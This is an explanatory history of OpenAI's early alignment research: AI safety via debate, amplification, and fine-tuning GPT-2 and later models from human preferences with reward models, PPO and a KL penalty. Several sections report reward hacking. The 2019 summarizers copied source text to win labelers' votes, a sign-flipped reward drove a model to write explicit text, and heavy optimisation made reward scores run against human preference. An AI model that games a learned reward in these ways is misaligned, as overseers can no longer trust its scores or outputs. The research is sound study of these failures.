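"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no good reply, Bob wins. The judge did not have to know about passports, because each agent had a reason to bring up what the other left out. If Alice had switched to Hawaii, she would have lost, because Bali was still a good enough counter to Alaska. Holding the agents to their original answers keeps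 the debate to a single line of argument, so it can be short.

The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and colleagues illustrate it with a debate about counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice says there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are really six. The judge can add, and can test one number, but has no time to test all 16. Alice has to split her total between the two halves of the range, and Bob picks the half where she is lying:

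| Range | Alice's count | How she splits it | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and Alice loses. She could have hidden the extra prime elsewhere, but her counts have to add up, so Bob can always find it. Doubling the range adds only one round, so 20 rounds are enough for numbers up to about a million.

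In theory, debate between perfect players can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who checks a proposed answer without a debate can settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. Irving and colleagues stressed that this was an analogy, since real judges and agents are far from perfect.

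The only machine learning experiment in "AI safety via debate" used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that saw six pixels of each image. When the pixels were random, it named the right digit 59.4 percent of the time. In the debate version, two players took turns choosing the pixels. One argued for the true digit, and the other for a false digit that it had to name in advance. The honest player won 88.9 percent of the time, or 74.4 percent when the dishonest player did not have to commit to one false digit. The players were search programs with full access to the judge, so the experiment did not show that agents could learn to debate.

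The group used pixels because conversational models in 2018 were too weak. MIT Technology Review's *How can we be sure AI will behave* also noted that the proposal needed more sophisticated technology than existed. Irving told the Future of Life Institute podcast that debating in natural language mattered more, because people use language to discuss abstract ideas and subtle moral questions. The team was trying to move the work from images to language, perhaps starting with a single criticism, in which one agent points to the faulty phrase in another's answer.

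The paper also lists many ways debate could fail. Judges may reject a sound argument because it conflicts with what they already believe. Some conclusions depend on weighing many pieces of evidence together, which is hard to do along a single line of argument. The honest side may also need an impractical amount of computation. In the prime example, an honest Alice has to know the correct count for the whole range. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) later introduced versions in which the honest side needs far fewer steps, even if the dishonest side can use exponentially many.

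### Amplification

The idea for debate grew out of amplification, which Christiano had developed earlier. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe a cycle:

1. A person takes a hard question and breaks it into easier ones.
2. Copies of the model answer the easier questions.
3. The person combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
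4. The model trains to give that final answer directly.

The model is then a slightly better assistant, so the person can use it to answer slightly harder questions.

Suppose a city must choose between two transit system designs. A quick human judgment may be poor, and useful data on the results could take ten years. With amplification, a person could ask copies of the model to compare the designs' usefulness, costs and risks. To compare usefulness, the copies might look at particular routes and groups of riders. The person would then decide how much each consideration matters, and the model would learn those value judgments along with the facts.

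The 2018 experiments were much simpler. In one of the five tasks, the model had to work out where an item ended up after the same shuffle of up to 64 items was repeated many times. To find the position after 16 shuffles, a program queried the model for the item's position after 8, then for where an item starting there would be after 8 more. The model first learned to answer for two or three shuffles, then for larger numbers.

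The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to break a question down, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a short handwritten program broke the questions down, so the results don't show whether people could do this for real problems. Christiano and colleagues wrote that imitating a person on realistic tasks might require "a high-quality language model." Their model was a transformer, like GPT, but its vocabulary had only 10 to 30 symbols.

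Amplification works only if the person thinks of the right questions. Irving gave the example of hiring, where studies have found that when resumes are identical, employers call back applicants with white-sounding names more often than those with Black-sounding names. A manager who never wonders whether the name made a difference will not ask the model about it. In a debate, the other agent could raise the issue.

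Irving's idea for debate also came partly from games. He had first imagined training one model to explain answers, another to explain the explanations, and so on without end. DeepMind's AlphaGo led him to see that if each model instead looked for flaws in the previous one's output, the result would be a two-player game, which machine learning already handled well. "AI Safety via Debate" cited self-play in Go, chess and Dota 2 as grounds for optimism. Game research therefore influenced the safety group's plans for language separately from PPO.

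DeepMind's safety researchers were working on a similar problem. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed recursive reward modeling, which trains agents on learned rewards and then uses those agents to help people judge the next, more capable ones. The method assumes that judging a result is easier than producing it. They noted that this assumption may fail for yes-or-no questions, but that asking for an explanation as well usually makes the answer easier to judge. Their plan covered reinforcement learning in general rather than language in particular.

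### GPT and GPT-2

OpenAI got a much better language model in June 2018, when Radford, Karthik Narasimhan, Tim Salimans and Ilya Sutskever released GPT. It was a transformer, which can directly access earlier tokens, whereas an LSTM relies on a running memory of them. They pretrained it on thousands of unpublished books, then fine-tuned it separately for tasks such as answering questions.

GPT-2 followed in February 2019. It had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as GPT, and learned from millions of web pages. It could attempt some tasks, including summarization, without any fine-tuning. At first, OpenAI released only a smaller version because it feared misuse. Radford, Jeffrey Wu, Rewon Child, David Luan, Amodei and Sutskever wrote the GPT-2 paper. Radford, Wu and Amodei also co-wrote the safety group's fine-tuning paper seven months later.

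With a pretrained language model, the safety group could now start from a policy that already wrote fluent text. The same pretraining could help the reward model, because scoring a text requires understanding it. Christiano recalls that the software to fine-tune such models took a lot of work to build, because his colleagues were building it while others were still developing GPT-2.

### Did safety research drive the scaling of language models?

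Amodei has described the two as closely connected. In 2019 he told the journalist Karen Hao that he wanted a language model strong enough to have a meaningful conversation with people about human values. Hao reports that Radford collected a larger dataset for GPT-2 while Amodei and other safety researchers trained progressively larger models.

In *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, a 2023 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said he had seen performance improve steadily with scale in speech recognition, Dota and robotics. GPT convinced him that language was the thing to scale, because a model that predicted text well was "halfway to everywhere" and could do many other tasks with a little fine-tuning. He said that when his group wrote about debate and amplification in 2018, they expected these methods to go beyond simple human feedback, but the quality of the models limited attempts at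 debate. He compared scaling and safety to two snakes coiled around each other. He also told Fortune in 2023 that a group at OpenAI had believed larger models would keep improving but would need something more to make them safe.

By then Amodei ran Anthropic, a rival company whose strategy assumes that safety research requires the most capable models, so he had a reason to emphasize the connection. The 2018 papers confirm that his group wanted better language models. But Radford had begun his work on predicting text independently of the safety group, so the group's needs can explain only part of OpenAI's interest in GPT.

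In a comment on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano wrote that he had expected debate and breaking down questions to start producing interesting results with models the size of Curie, a mid-sized version of GPT-3. The models would in fact have had to be about 100 times larger. He thinks one could argue that the group should have waited and worked on methods suited to smaller models. In his view, the strongest argument that the group did harm is that people motivated by safety helped train language models at all, rather than that they developed RLHF.

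### The Charter, the capped-profit company and Microsoft

In April 2018, OpenAI published a Charter that committed it to ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. The Charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It also committed OpenAI to doing safety research and staying at the cutting edge of AI, but did not favor language over games or robotics.

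In March 2019, a month after announcing GPT-2, OpenAI created a company that could take outside investment, under the control of the original nonprofit. OpenAI said it would need billions of dollars for computing and staff. The company capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. That July, Microsoft invested $1 billion and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider.

These changes gave OpenAI the means to train larger models of any kind. The best evidence connecting them to language is Hao's account of the Microsoft deal. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates had doubts about the deal and was not impressed by OpenAI's work on Dota or robotics. He wanted a model that could digest books and answer questions about them. In April 2019, OpenAI researchers showed him an improved version of GPT-2, which persuaded him enough for the deal to go ahead.

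If Hao is right, language helped OpenAI raise money from Microsoft, and the deal gave OpenAI's leaders a commercial reason to keep enlarging its language models. The deal cannot explain why the safety group chose language, because Irving's team had started that work the year before. The team published its first results with GPT-2 two months after Microsoft announced its investment.

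## Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences, 2019

In September 2019, OpenAI's safety group published the results of applying its 2017 method to a language model. People compared pieces of text instead of video clips, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and PPO trained GPT-2 to write text that scored well. Ziegler and colleagues used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, about half the size of the largest one, and gave it four tasks:

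- Continue a passage from a book in a positive and happy way.
- Continue a passage from a book with vivid physical description.
- Summarize a news article from CNN or the Daily Mail.
- Summarize a post from the website Reddit.

For the two style tasks, the team first trained GPT-2 further on books. The model then continued book excerpts of 32 to 64 tokens with 24 more. For the summary tasks, the main runs started from the original GPT-2, without any example summaries. The model received up to 500 tokens followed by "TL;DR:", internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read", and wrote up to 75.

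### Four candidates and one choice

Scale AI supplied the labelers. Each labeler read a text and four candidate continuations or summaries, then picked the best. Reading a news article takes much longer than watching a two-second clip, so the researchers offered four options instead of two to get more information from each reading.

An earlier version asked for ratings from 1 to 10, which could have given the researchers more information. But good labelers used the scale differently from one another, and their ratings drifted as the model's writing changed. If most ratings were 7 or 8, a labeler could also pass the quality checks without reading carefully.

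The reward model gives each text a score r. Its predicted probability that the labeler picks text b is:

P(b) = e^(r_b) / (e^(r_0) + e^(r_1) + e^(r_2) + e^(r_3))

Training minimizes −log P(b), which extends the 2017 loss to four options. If the scores are 1, 0, 0 and −1, the predicted probabilities are about 53, 20, 20 and 7 percent. The loss is 0.63 if the labeler picks the first text and 2.63 if the labeler picks the last.

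A few thousand human choices are too few to train a network to score English text from scratch, so the team started the reward model from a copy of the language model. They gave it a new, randomly initialized final layer that outputs a single number. They made only one pass through the comparisons during training, to keep the model from memorizing them. They also rescaled its scores so that the original language model's texts averaged 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A score of 1.5 therefore means that the reward model rates a text 1.5 standard deviations above the original model's average.

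The policy and the reward model started from the same language model but were separate networks. The researchers tried several times to make them share parameters, hoping this would keep the reward model strong enough to resist exploits. This did not work because the reward model had far less training data (at most 60,000 comparisons) than the policy (2 million episodes).

### The KL penalty

PPO did not train the policy on the reward model's score alone. It used this reward:

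R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

Here x is the opening text and y is the model's continuation. π(y|x) is the probability of y given x under the policy being trained, and ρ(y|x) is its probability under the original model, which stays fixed. β sets the weight of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own continuations is the KL divergence between the policy and the original model.

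Suppose a summary has a score of 1.5 and a log-ratio of 10, which means the policy is about 22,000 times as likely as the original model to write it. The reward is 1.5 − 0.3 = 1.2 with β = 0.03, the value the team used for Reddit posts, and 1.5 − 1.0 = 0.5 with β = 0.1, the value for news articles. A more ordinary summary with a score of 0.9 and a log-ratio of 2 would get 0.84 and 0.7 respectively, so the first summary gets the higher reward only under the weaker penalty.

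The penalty had three purposes:

1. **Variety.** A policy that always writes its favorite text gives that text a very high probability, which makes the log-ratio large. The penalty therefore does the job of the entropy bonus in earlier work.
2. **Reliable scores.** The reward model learned from text that resembled GPT-2's own writing. Its scores mean less for text that looks nothing like it.
3. **Sense.** In the style tasks, labelers judged only the style. The penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

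PPO's clipping could not replace this penalty, because clipping discourages large changes within one round of updates, but the policy can still move far from its starting point over thousands of small rounds. In a test with an automatic sentiment score and no penalty, the model wrote "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" Adding an ordinary entropy bonus still produced nonsense.

The best possible policy for a given β has a simple form:

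π_best(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

The optimal policy multiplies the original model's probability for each text by a factor that grows with the score. With β = 0.1, an extra 0.1 points of score makes a text 2.7 times as likely relative to the others. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this as updating a belief, with the original model as the starting belief and the reward as the evidence. They also show that maximizing reward without the penalty collapses the model onto a narrow set of outputs. In OpenAI's test with the automatic score, policies were well short of this optimum after 2 million episodes, though longer training closed most of the gap.

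Later evidence casts some doubt on the second purpose. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites experiments in which Gao and colleagues compared policies at the same KL distance from the original model. Policies trained with an explicit KL penalty scored higher on the learned reward model but no higher by the true standard, so stopping training at a chosen distance would have protected against a faulty reward model about as well as the penalty did.

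### Choosing the size of the penalty

Two runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the original model, which made them hard to compare. For the style tasks, the team instead chose a target distance and adjusted β during training:

e = clip( (KL − KL_target) / KL_target , −0.2 , 0.2 )

β ← β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

The target KL divergence for positive sentiment was 10. If the measured divergence is 13, the relative error is 0.3, which the formula clips to 0.2, so β rises by 2 percent. If the divergence stays that high, β doubles after about 35 adjustments. If the divergence falls to 9, β drops by 1 percent. This controller resembles the adaptive penalty in the 2017 PPO paper but adjusts β more gradually.

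PyTorch's reinforcement learning library still includes this controller and credits OpenAI's 2019 code. Few people now need it. According to Lambert's *Lecture 10*, practitioners went back to using a small fixed β, and many recipes for training reasoning models and agents have no KL penalty.

### Where the penalty came from

OpenAI's researchers took the idea of the penalty from Natasha Jaques's work at Google Brain and MIT. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a network to predict the next note of a melody, then used reinforcement learning to teach it rules of music theory. They kept a fixed copy of the original network and penalized the new one for diverging from it. They reasoned that hand-written rewards are rarely complete, so the network should keep most of what it learned from real music. They also used the method to generate descriptions of drug-like molecules.

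Their objective was r/c − KL, where c is a constant. Multiplying it by c gives r − c · KL, which is OpenAI's formula with c in place of β.

In July 2019, two months before OpenAI's paper, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues applied the penalty to chatbots in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*. They split it into two parts. One rewards words that are likely under the original model, which keeps the conversation realistic. The other rewards variety, because chatbots tend to end up repeating a few replies.

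Both projects used forms of Q-learning rather than PPO. The chatbot project also took its rewards from signs in users' replies, such as positive sentiment and conversation length. Jaques and colleagues thought that asking people to press a button to give feedback would not scale, whereas OpenAI paid for tens of thousands of explicit choices. OpenAI's contribution was to combine the penalty with a larger pretrained model, a reward model trained on those choices, and PPO.

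### What OpenAI reused from PPO2

Ziegler and colleagues stated that they trained the policy with the PPO2 version of PPO from Baselines, and cited the collection. This is direct evidence that an algorithm developed on robots and Atari games passed to language models inside OpenAI. They listed the settings they chose and left the rest at their defaults, which appear in *ppo2.py*, the file in Baselines that runs the training:

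| Setting | PPO2 default | GPT-2, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Passes through each batch | 4 | 4 |
| Groups per pass | 4 | 1 |
| Discount factor γ | 0.99 | 1 |
| λ, for estimating advantages | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Clip range ε | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Step size | 0.0003 | 0.000014 (style), 0.000007 (summaries) |

Each batch held 1,024 texts in the style tasks and 512 in the summary tasks, so 2 million episodes came to about 2,000 batches for style and 3,900 for summaries. The program made four updates with each batch, one per pass.

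Most of the changes suit the new task. The reward model scores only finished texts, so a discount would give early tokens less credit for a good result. With γ = 0.99, the first token of a 75-token summary would get less than half the credit of the last. The much smaller steps also make sense, because the network already writes well and could lose that ability with larger ones.

OpenAI released code for the project, along with human labels and some trained models. The code's documentation, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *lm-human-preferences*, describes programs for training reward models and fine-tuning language models with them, but none for collecting labels. OpenAI had tested the release only on the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters.

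The released code has its own PPO training program. PPO2 runs the policy in an environment, such as an Atari game, but a language model writing a summary has no such environment. The new program instead generates a batch of texts, scores them and updates the policy. Huang and colleagues, who rebuilt the code in 2023, traced several of its details to PPO2 or found that PPO2 handles them the same way. These details include PPO2's two undocumented steps, clipping changes in the value function and normalizing the advantages.

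The KL penalty was the main addition, and the program applies it to each token. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a model writes three tokens whose log-probabilities have changed by −0.33, −0.04 and +0.64 since training began. With β = 0.15, the starting value in the released code, the first two tokens receive small rewards of 0.05 and 0.006, and the third receives a penalty of 0.095. The reward model's score, 0.4 in this example, is added only to the last token, bringing its total to about 0.305. PPO then treats these numbers like points in a game and uses the value function to assign credit among the tokens.

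So the algorithm, most of its settings and some of its undocumented tricks carried over, but the program around them was largely new. The 2023 reproduction also shows how much such details matter. Huang and colleagues matched OpenAI's learning curves on the style tasks only after noticing that two software libraries, TensorFlow and PyTorch, implement a standard optimizer called Adam slightly differently. Early in training, PPO clipped 4.4 times as many ratios with PyTorch's version as with TensorFlow's, and the policy moved about six times as far by the team's estimate of KL divergence.

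### Changing the style with 5,000 comparisons

The researchers first tested the method on a reward they could measure. They trained a classifier on Amazon reviews to predict whether text was positive, then used its choices in place of a human labeler's. A small GPT-2 trained using 20,000 to 60,000 of these choices did nearly as well as one trained directly on the classifier's scores.

Fine-tuning on human judgments worked with far less data. When the model was tuned on 5,000 comparisons, labelers preferred its continuations over those of the original model 88 percent of the time on the positive sentiment task and 86 percent on the description task. Each figure is based on 1,024 passages, with three labelers voting on every passage. Increasing the number of comparisons to 20,000 made almost no difference.

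One passage ends with three people walking up to a senior constable at a police station. The original model continued it with ordinary greetings and questions. In all three samples from the tuned model, the constable smiles at the people.

Labelers also preferred the model trained on human choices to the one trained on the Amazon classifier 77 percent of the time. This supports using human feedback, since the classifier was a reasonable automatic measure of positive writing. But the task was easy, because GPT-2 could already write cheerfully and training only had to make it do so more often.

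### Summaries that copied

Researchers had been training summarizers with reinforcement learning for years, usually with ROUGE as the reward. ROUGE counts how many short word sequences from a human-written reference summary also appear in the model's summary. Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) found in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* that more than half of the summaries with high ROUGE scores were not good by human ratings.

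Böhm and colleagues, mostly at the Technical University of Darmstadt, published a similar method in the same month as OpenAI, so the idea did not depend on OpenAI's work on games. They trained a reward model on existing ratings of 2,500 news summaries and used it for reinforcement learning. People rated the resulting summaries higher than those from systems trained with ROUGE as the reward. OpenAI worked at a larger scale, fine-tuned a large language model for both the policy and the reward model, and collected new human judgments during training.

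OpenAI's main summarizers used 60,000 comparisons. The table gives the percentage of texts for which labelers preferred their summaries to the alternative:

| Alternative | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-2 fine-tuned on example summaries | 97% | 80% |
| GPT-2 fine-tuned on examples, then on comparisons | 80% | 74% |
| Human-written reference summaries | 96% | 84% |
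| First three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

The results were suspicious because a model beat human writers 96 percent of the time but lost to the first three sentences of a Reddit post. When the researchers read the summaries, they saw that the models were mostly copying. The models took 71 percent of their sentences word for word from the source when summarizing Reddit posts, and 98 percent when summarizing news articles.

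The researchers called the models "smart copiers" because they did not always copy the beginning of the text. For Reddit posts, 28 percent of the model's summaries started with the same three words as the post, but only 0.2 percent did when the post opened with a word such as "hi" or "okay". The model may not have learned this from the reward model, since the original GPT-2 also skipped such openings.

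### Were the models exploiting the labelers?

Copying has a real advantage, which is that it usually keeps the facts right. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each model on each dataset and counted those that made only claims the source supported:

| Model | Sentences copied (Reddit / news) | Accurate summaries out of 30 (Reddit / news) |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 4% / 8% | 6 / 6 |
| Fine-tuned on examples | 3% / 16% | 8 / 19 |
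| Fine-tuned on examples, then on comparisons | 6% / 30% | 11 / 20 |
| Trained on 60,000 comparisons | 71% / 98% | 26 / 29 |

The models that paraphrased often swapped names or combined sentences into false claims. The instructions told labelers to mark down inaccurate summaries but did not mention copying. For news articles, they also told labelers to mark down quotations that did not appear word for word in the article. The original GPT-2 occasionally copied, and labelers picked those summaries because they were accurate, so training made copying more common. On this reading, copying was the easiest way to satisfy the instructions, which were incomplete.

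Labelers preferred copied text to the human-written references, even though the researchers read the references and found them accurate and better at conveying the overall message. OpenAI's explanation was that labelers wanted to work quickly, and checking for copied text is much faster than checking whether a paraphrase is true. They could follow the rule "if the summary copies, then select it."

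The copying was therefore a reward exploit, made possible by the labelers' shortcut as the one in CoastRunners was by the reappearing targets. The researchers wanted good summaries, but the reward model learned what the labelers actually chose, and the policy learned to produce it. In 2017, a camera angle had misled evaluators about what a simulated hand was doing. The labelers in this case were not misled about what the text said, but they judged it by a different standard from the one OpenAI had in mind.

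Both explanations can be true. Copying probably began to spread because it was accurate, and the labelers' habit then led them to reward it more than its accuracy deserved. The win rates in the table could not reveal the problem, because the same pool of labelers supplied the training data and judged the results. Ziegler and colleagues called this kind of evaluation "perilous" and printed samples so that readers could judge for themselves.

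Of the team's models, the one trained on example summaries before the human comparisons scored highest on ROUGE, an automatic measure. But labelers preferred, by a wide margin, the model that copied far more.

It is unclear how reliably the method produces copiers. Huang and colleagues trained one summarization model with OpenAI's code, which took almost four days on a machine costing about $31 an hour. The reward rose, but the model did not become a smart copier, and its output looked badly overfitted. They described the training as brittle. They did not try to reproduce the summarization results in full, and some of OpenAI's original data was missing or corrupted.

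### The night the reward changed sign

During one run on the sentiment task, a code change reversed the sign of the reward, so training pushed the model to write what labelers liked least.

Reversing the whole formula would normally have produced gibberish, because the KL penalty, a deduction for moving away from GPT-2, would have become a bonus. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty itself, which made it a deduction again. The model kept writing fluent English while training pushed it toward the lowest possible score. The instructions told labelers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening passage was innocent.

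The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. They pointed to Toyota's Andon cord, which workers can pull to stop the production line when they see a defect. A similar mechanism would have let any labeler stop the run.

In ordinary software, an error like this often makes a program crash or fail. Here every part worked, including the penalty meant to keep the model's writing sensible. The penalty kept the model close to normal English, which includes plenty of text that nobody wanted.

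### Why live data collection was too hard to run

For summaries, as in the earlier Atari experiments, the researchers kept collecting comparisons during training, in this case almost continuously. They trained a reward model before PPO began and retrained it 19 times as labels arrived. They planned to collect three-quarters of the labels added during training by the halfway point of the run. The program kept at least 1,000 questions waiting for labelers, and PPO paused if answers fell behind.

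Labelers preferred summaries from the model trained on comparisons collected live to those from a model trained on the same number of comparisons of the original GPT-2's text. The split was 64 to 36 percent on Reddit posts and 65 to 35 percent on news articles. The researchers warned that runs varied a lot and that repeating them with human labelers was expensive. In the style tasks, live collection made no real difference.

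Collecting labels, training the reward model and training the policy at the same time was also very hard, because a bug in one part broke everything. Engineers often had to switch to a simpler setup with fixed data, find and fix the bug there, and switch back.

Label quality was a bigger problem. Scale had to return answers within about 30 minutes of the model writing the text, which left little time to check them. By the time Scale's system identified a careless labeler, the reward model might already have trained on that person's answers. The team often learned that quality had dropped only after a training run ended. Ziegler and colleagues thought that data quality was the main limit on their results, and that collecting labels during training was one reason they had failed to notice and discourage the preference for copying.

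Even careful people disagreed about which text was best. When two of the researchers judged the same four options, they chose the same one about 60 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. Two labelers agreed 38 percent of the time on sentiment and 46 percent on Reddit summaries. A researcher and a labeler agreed 44 percent of the time on sentiment and 38 percent on summaries, so on summaries they agreed less often than two labelers did. The labelers may have shared a standard that the researchers did not, but the estimates are too imprecise to confirm this.

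Comparing summaries is hard partly because each one may have a different fault. If one leaves out the main point and another gets a name wrong, the labeler has to decide which is worse. The researchers suggested asking people to describe a problem with a summary or correct it, since people who disagree about which fault is worse may still agree that both are real. They also planned to stop collecting labels live and gather them in large batches between rounds of training, which would leave time to check them.

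## Learning to summarize from human feedback, 2020

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) was OpenAI's second attempt at training summarizers, a year after its first ones mostly copied from the source text. It kept the basic method of human comparisons, a reward model and PPO. This time labelers preferred the model's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones, and the researchers' judgments usually matched the labelers'. Six of the nine authors had also co-written the 2019 paper, and Christiano led the team.

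They changed almost everything around the algorithm:

| | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgments | 60,000 choices among four summaries | 64,832 choices between two |
| Timing | Almost continuous, during training | Large batches, between rounds of training |
| Size of the policy | 774 million parameters | 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion |
| Starting point of the main runs | GPT-2, with no example summaries | A model fine-tuned on human-written summaries |
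| Value function | Shares the policy's network | Has its own network |
| PPO episodes | 2 million | 1 million |

The number of judgments hardly rose, and each one carried less information because it involved two options instead of four. More data therefore can't explain the improvement. But the team made most of these changes together, so the results don't show how much each change contributed.

### Training the labelers

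OpenAI said that labelers in the earlier project often gave high ratings to summaries that the researchers thought were average. For the new project, the company hired about 80 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling services. It paid them by the hour rather than by the summary, which removed one reason to hurry, although they still had to meet a minimum speed.

The work went as follows:

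1. The researchers compared many summaries themselves, discussed disagreements with a few labelers, and wrote instructions.
2. New labelers did paid practice. For some comparisons they learned at once which summary the researchers had picked and why.
3. Before reading a post, the labeler wrote down what each summary seemed to mean. This exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss once you know the story.
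4. The labeler then compared the two summaries, using a nine-point scale to record which was better and how sure they were.
5. Between 10 and 20 percent of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool. The researchers used these to measure agreement, give feedback and find the weakest labelers, whom they dismissed.

Collecting the data in batches left time for all this, unlike the live collection of 2019.

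On summaries from one of the supervised models, labelers agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent. Over the whole training set, the estimated agreement between labelers and researchers was 73 percent. In 2019, labelers had agreed with researchers less often than with each other, though those figures aren't directly comparable because they used four options.

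Agreement between researchers rose to about 95 percent when they discussed the comparisons, so much of the disagreement may reflect how hard the judgments are rather than fixed differences in taste. A majority vote of three labelers matched the researchers 77 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a single labeler. OpenAI still usually paid for only one opinion per comparison so that it could cover more comparisons. Discarding the answers that labelers were unsure about made the reward model worse.

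Stiennon and colleagues used their own judgment as the standard throughout. They thought this was acceptable for summaries but probably not for tasks where people disagree about what counts as good. For those tasks, they wrote that members of the affected groups should help define good behavior.

### The training pipeline

The team focused on Reddit posts because news articles were too easy to summarize by copying. They kept only posts whose writers had added a summary of 24 to 48 tokens. This left 123,169 posts, about two-thirds of them about relationships. Their models resembled GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2 that OpenAI had introduced that year.

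Training began with supervised fine-tuning on the human-written summaries. The resulting model served as the starting point for both the policy and the reward model. With two options, the reward model's loss takes the same form as in 2017, without the correction for random answers:

loss = −log σ(r_better − r_worse), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_better is the score of the summary the labeler chose. In one test, a person corrected a summary by changing "loved me" to "liked me", which raised its score by 0.82. So the reward model predicted a σ(0.82) = 69 percent chance that a labeler would pick the corrected version.

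PPO then trained the policy on this score minus a KL penalty (β = 0.05) for moving away from the supervised model. The discount factor, λ and the number of passes through each batch were the same as in 2019.

Stiennon and colleagues' main change to the reinforcement learning setup was to give the value function a separate network, initialized as a copy of the reward model. The value function's first estimates are poor, and when it shares parameters with the policy, the updates that correct them can damage a policy that already writes well. The Atari agents of 2017 started without any skill that such updates could damage. In a direct comparison, the policy earned clearly higher rewards with this setup, though it required more memory.

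The team planned to alternate between collecting comparisons and training, but they ended up improvising. They trained reward models in four rounds, the first on about 11,000 comparisons and the last on about 65,000. For each new batch of comparisons, they chose whichever models' summaries seemed most useful to compare.

### Results on Reddit posts and news

Labelers preferred summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written ones 61 percent of the time. The rate was 43 percent for a model ten times as large trained only on example summaries, and about 70 percent for the 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback. Labelers also gave 45 percent of the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries a perfect score of 7, compared with 23 percent of the human-written ones.

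The copying had largely disappeared. Measured by shared word pairs, the overlap between the larger model's summaries and the posts was 46 percent, compared with 49 percent for the supervised model it started from. The smaller model copied a little more than its supervised version.

Labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models learned to write up to the length limit. Labelers preferred the larger model's summaries to the human-written reference summaries 70 percent of the time, or 65 percent after a statistical correction for length, so most of the gain remained. The reward model was more biased toward length than the labelers were. When someone improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version about 76 percent of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 63 to 66 percent of the time.

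Human-written Reddit summaries are also easy to beat, because people often wrote them hastily. Beating them doesn't mean that the model wrote better than a careful person would.

The team next applied the Reddit models to CNN and Daily Mail articles without further training. Labelers rated these summaries from 1 to 7. Except for T5, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, the models in this table have 6.7 billion:

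| Source of the summary | Average characters | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training on Reddit | 127 | 4.41 |
| Pretraining only | 142 | 4.60 |
| Human feedback on Reddit | 175 | 5.25 |
| Supervised training on news | 300 | 5.40 |
| Human-written highlights | 314 | 5.54 |
| T5, fine-tuned on news | 316 | 5.92 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

Training on human feedback about summaries of Reddit posts also improved summaries of news articles, while supervised training on Reddit did not. OpenAI reported that the model trained on feedback would beat the human-written highlights at equal length, but this is an extrapolation, because its summaries were only about half as long as the highlights.

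The labelers were now well trained, but they still ranked the article's opening sentences first, as the 2019 labelers had. The researchers examined 20 cases in which labelers had strongly preferred the opening to the human-written highlights. In 13, the highlights left out a key point, often because the writer assumed that readers had seen the headline. In 10, they contained information that wasn't in the article. The researchers concluded that the labelers' judgments were reasonable. The earlier labelers' preference for copied text may therefore have been partly justified, at least for news.

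### When a higher score means a worse summary

Stiennon and colleagues also measured how far PPO could push up a reward model's scores before they stopped meaning anything.

The researchers trained several copies of the same summarizer against a fixed, earlier reward model with 1.3 billion parameters. Each copy had a different KL penalty coefficient, β, and those with a smaller β moved further from the starting model. Labelers compared each copy's summaries with human-written ones, and the researchers compared the resulting win rates with those the reward model predicted.

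| β | KL divergence from the starting model |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.8 |
| 0.07 | 9.4 |
| 0.05 | 19 |
| Not reported | 250 |

A divergence of 19, spread evenly over a 48-token summary, makes each chosen token about 1.5 times as likely as it was under the starting model. A divergence of 250 makes each token about 180 times as likely.

At first, the predicted and actual win rates both rose. At larger divergences, the predicted rate kept rising while labelers liked the summaries less and less. Eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human preference. OpenAI found that the best summaries had about the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of human-written ones. The final models were trained against a later reward model and ended at divergences of 18 for the smaller model and 14 for the larger.

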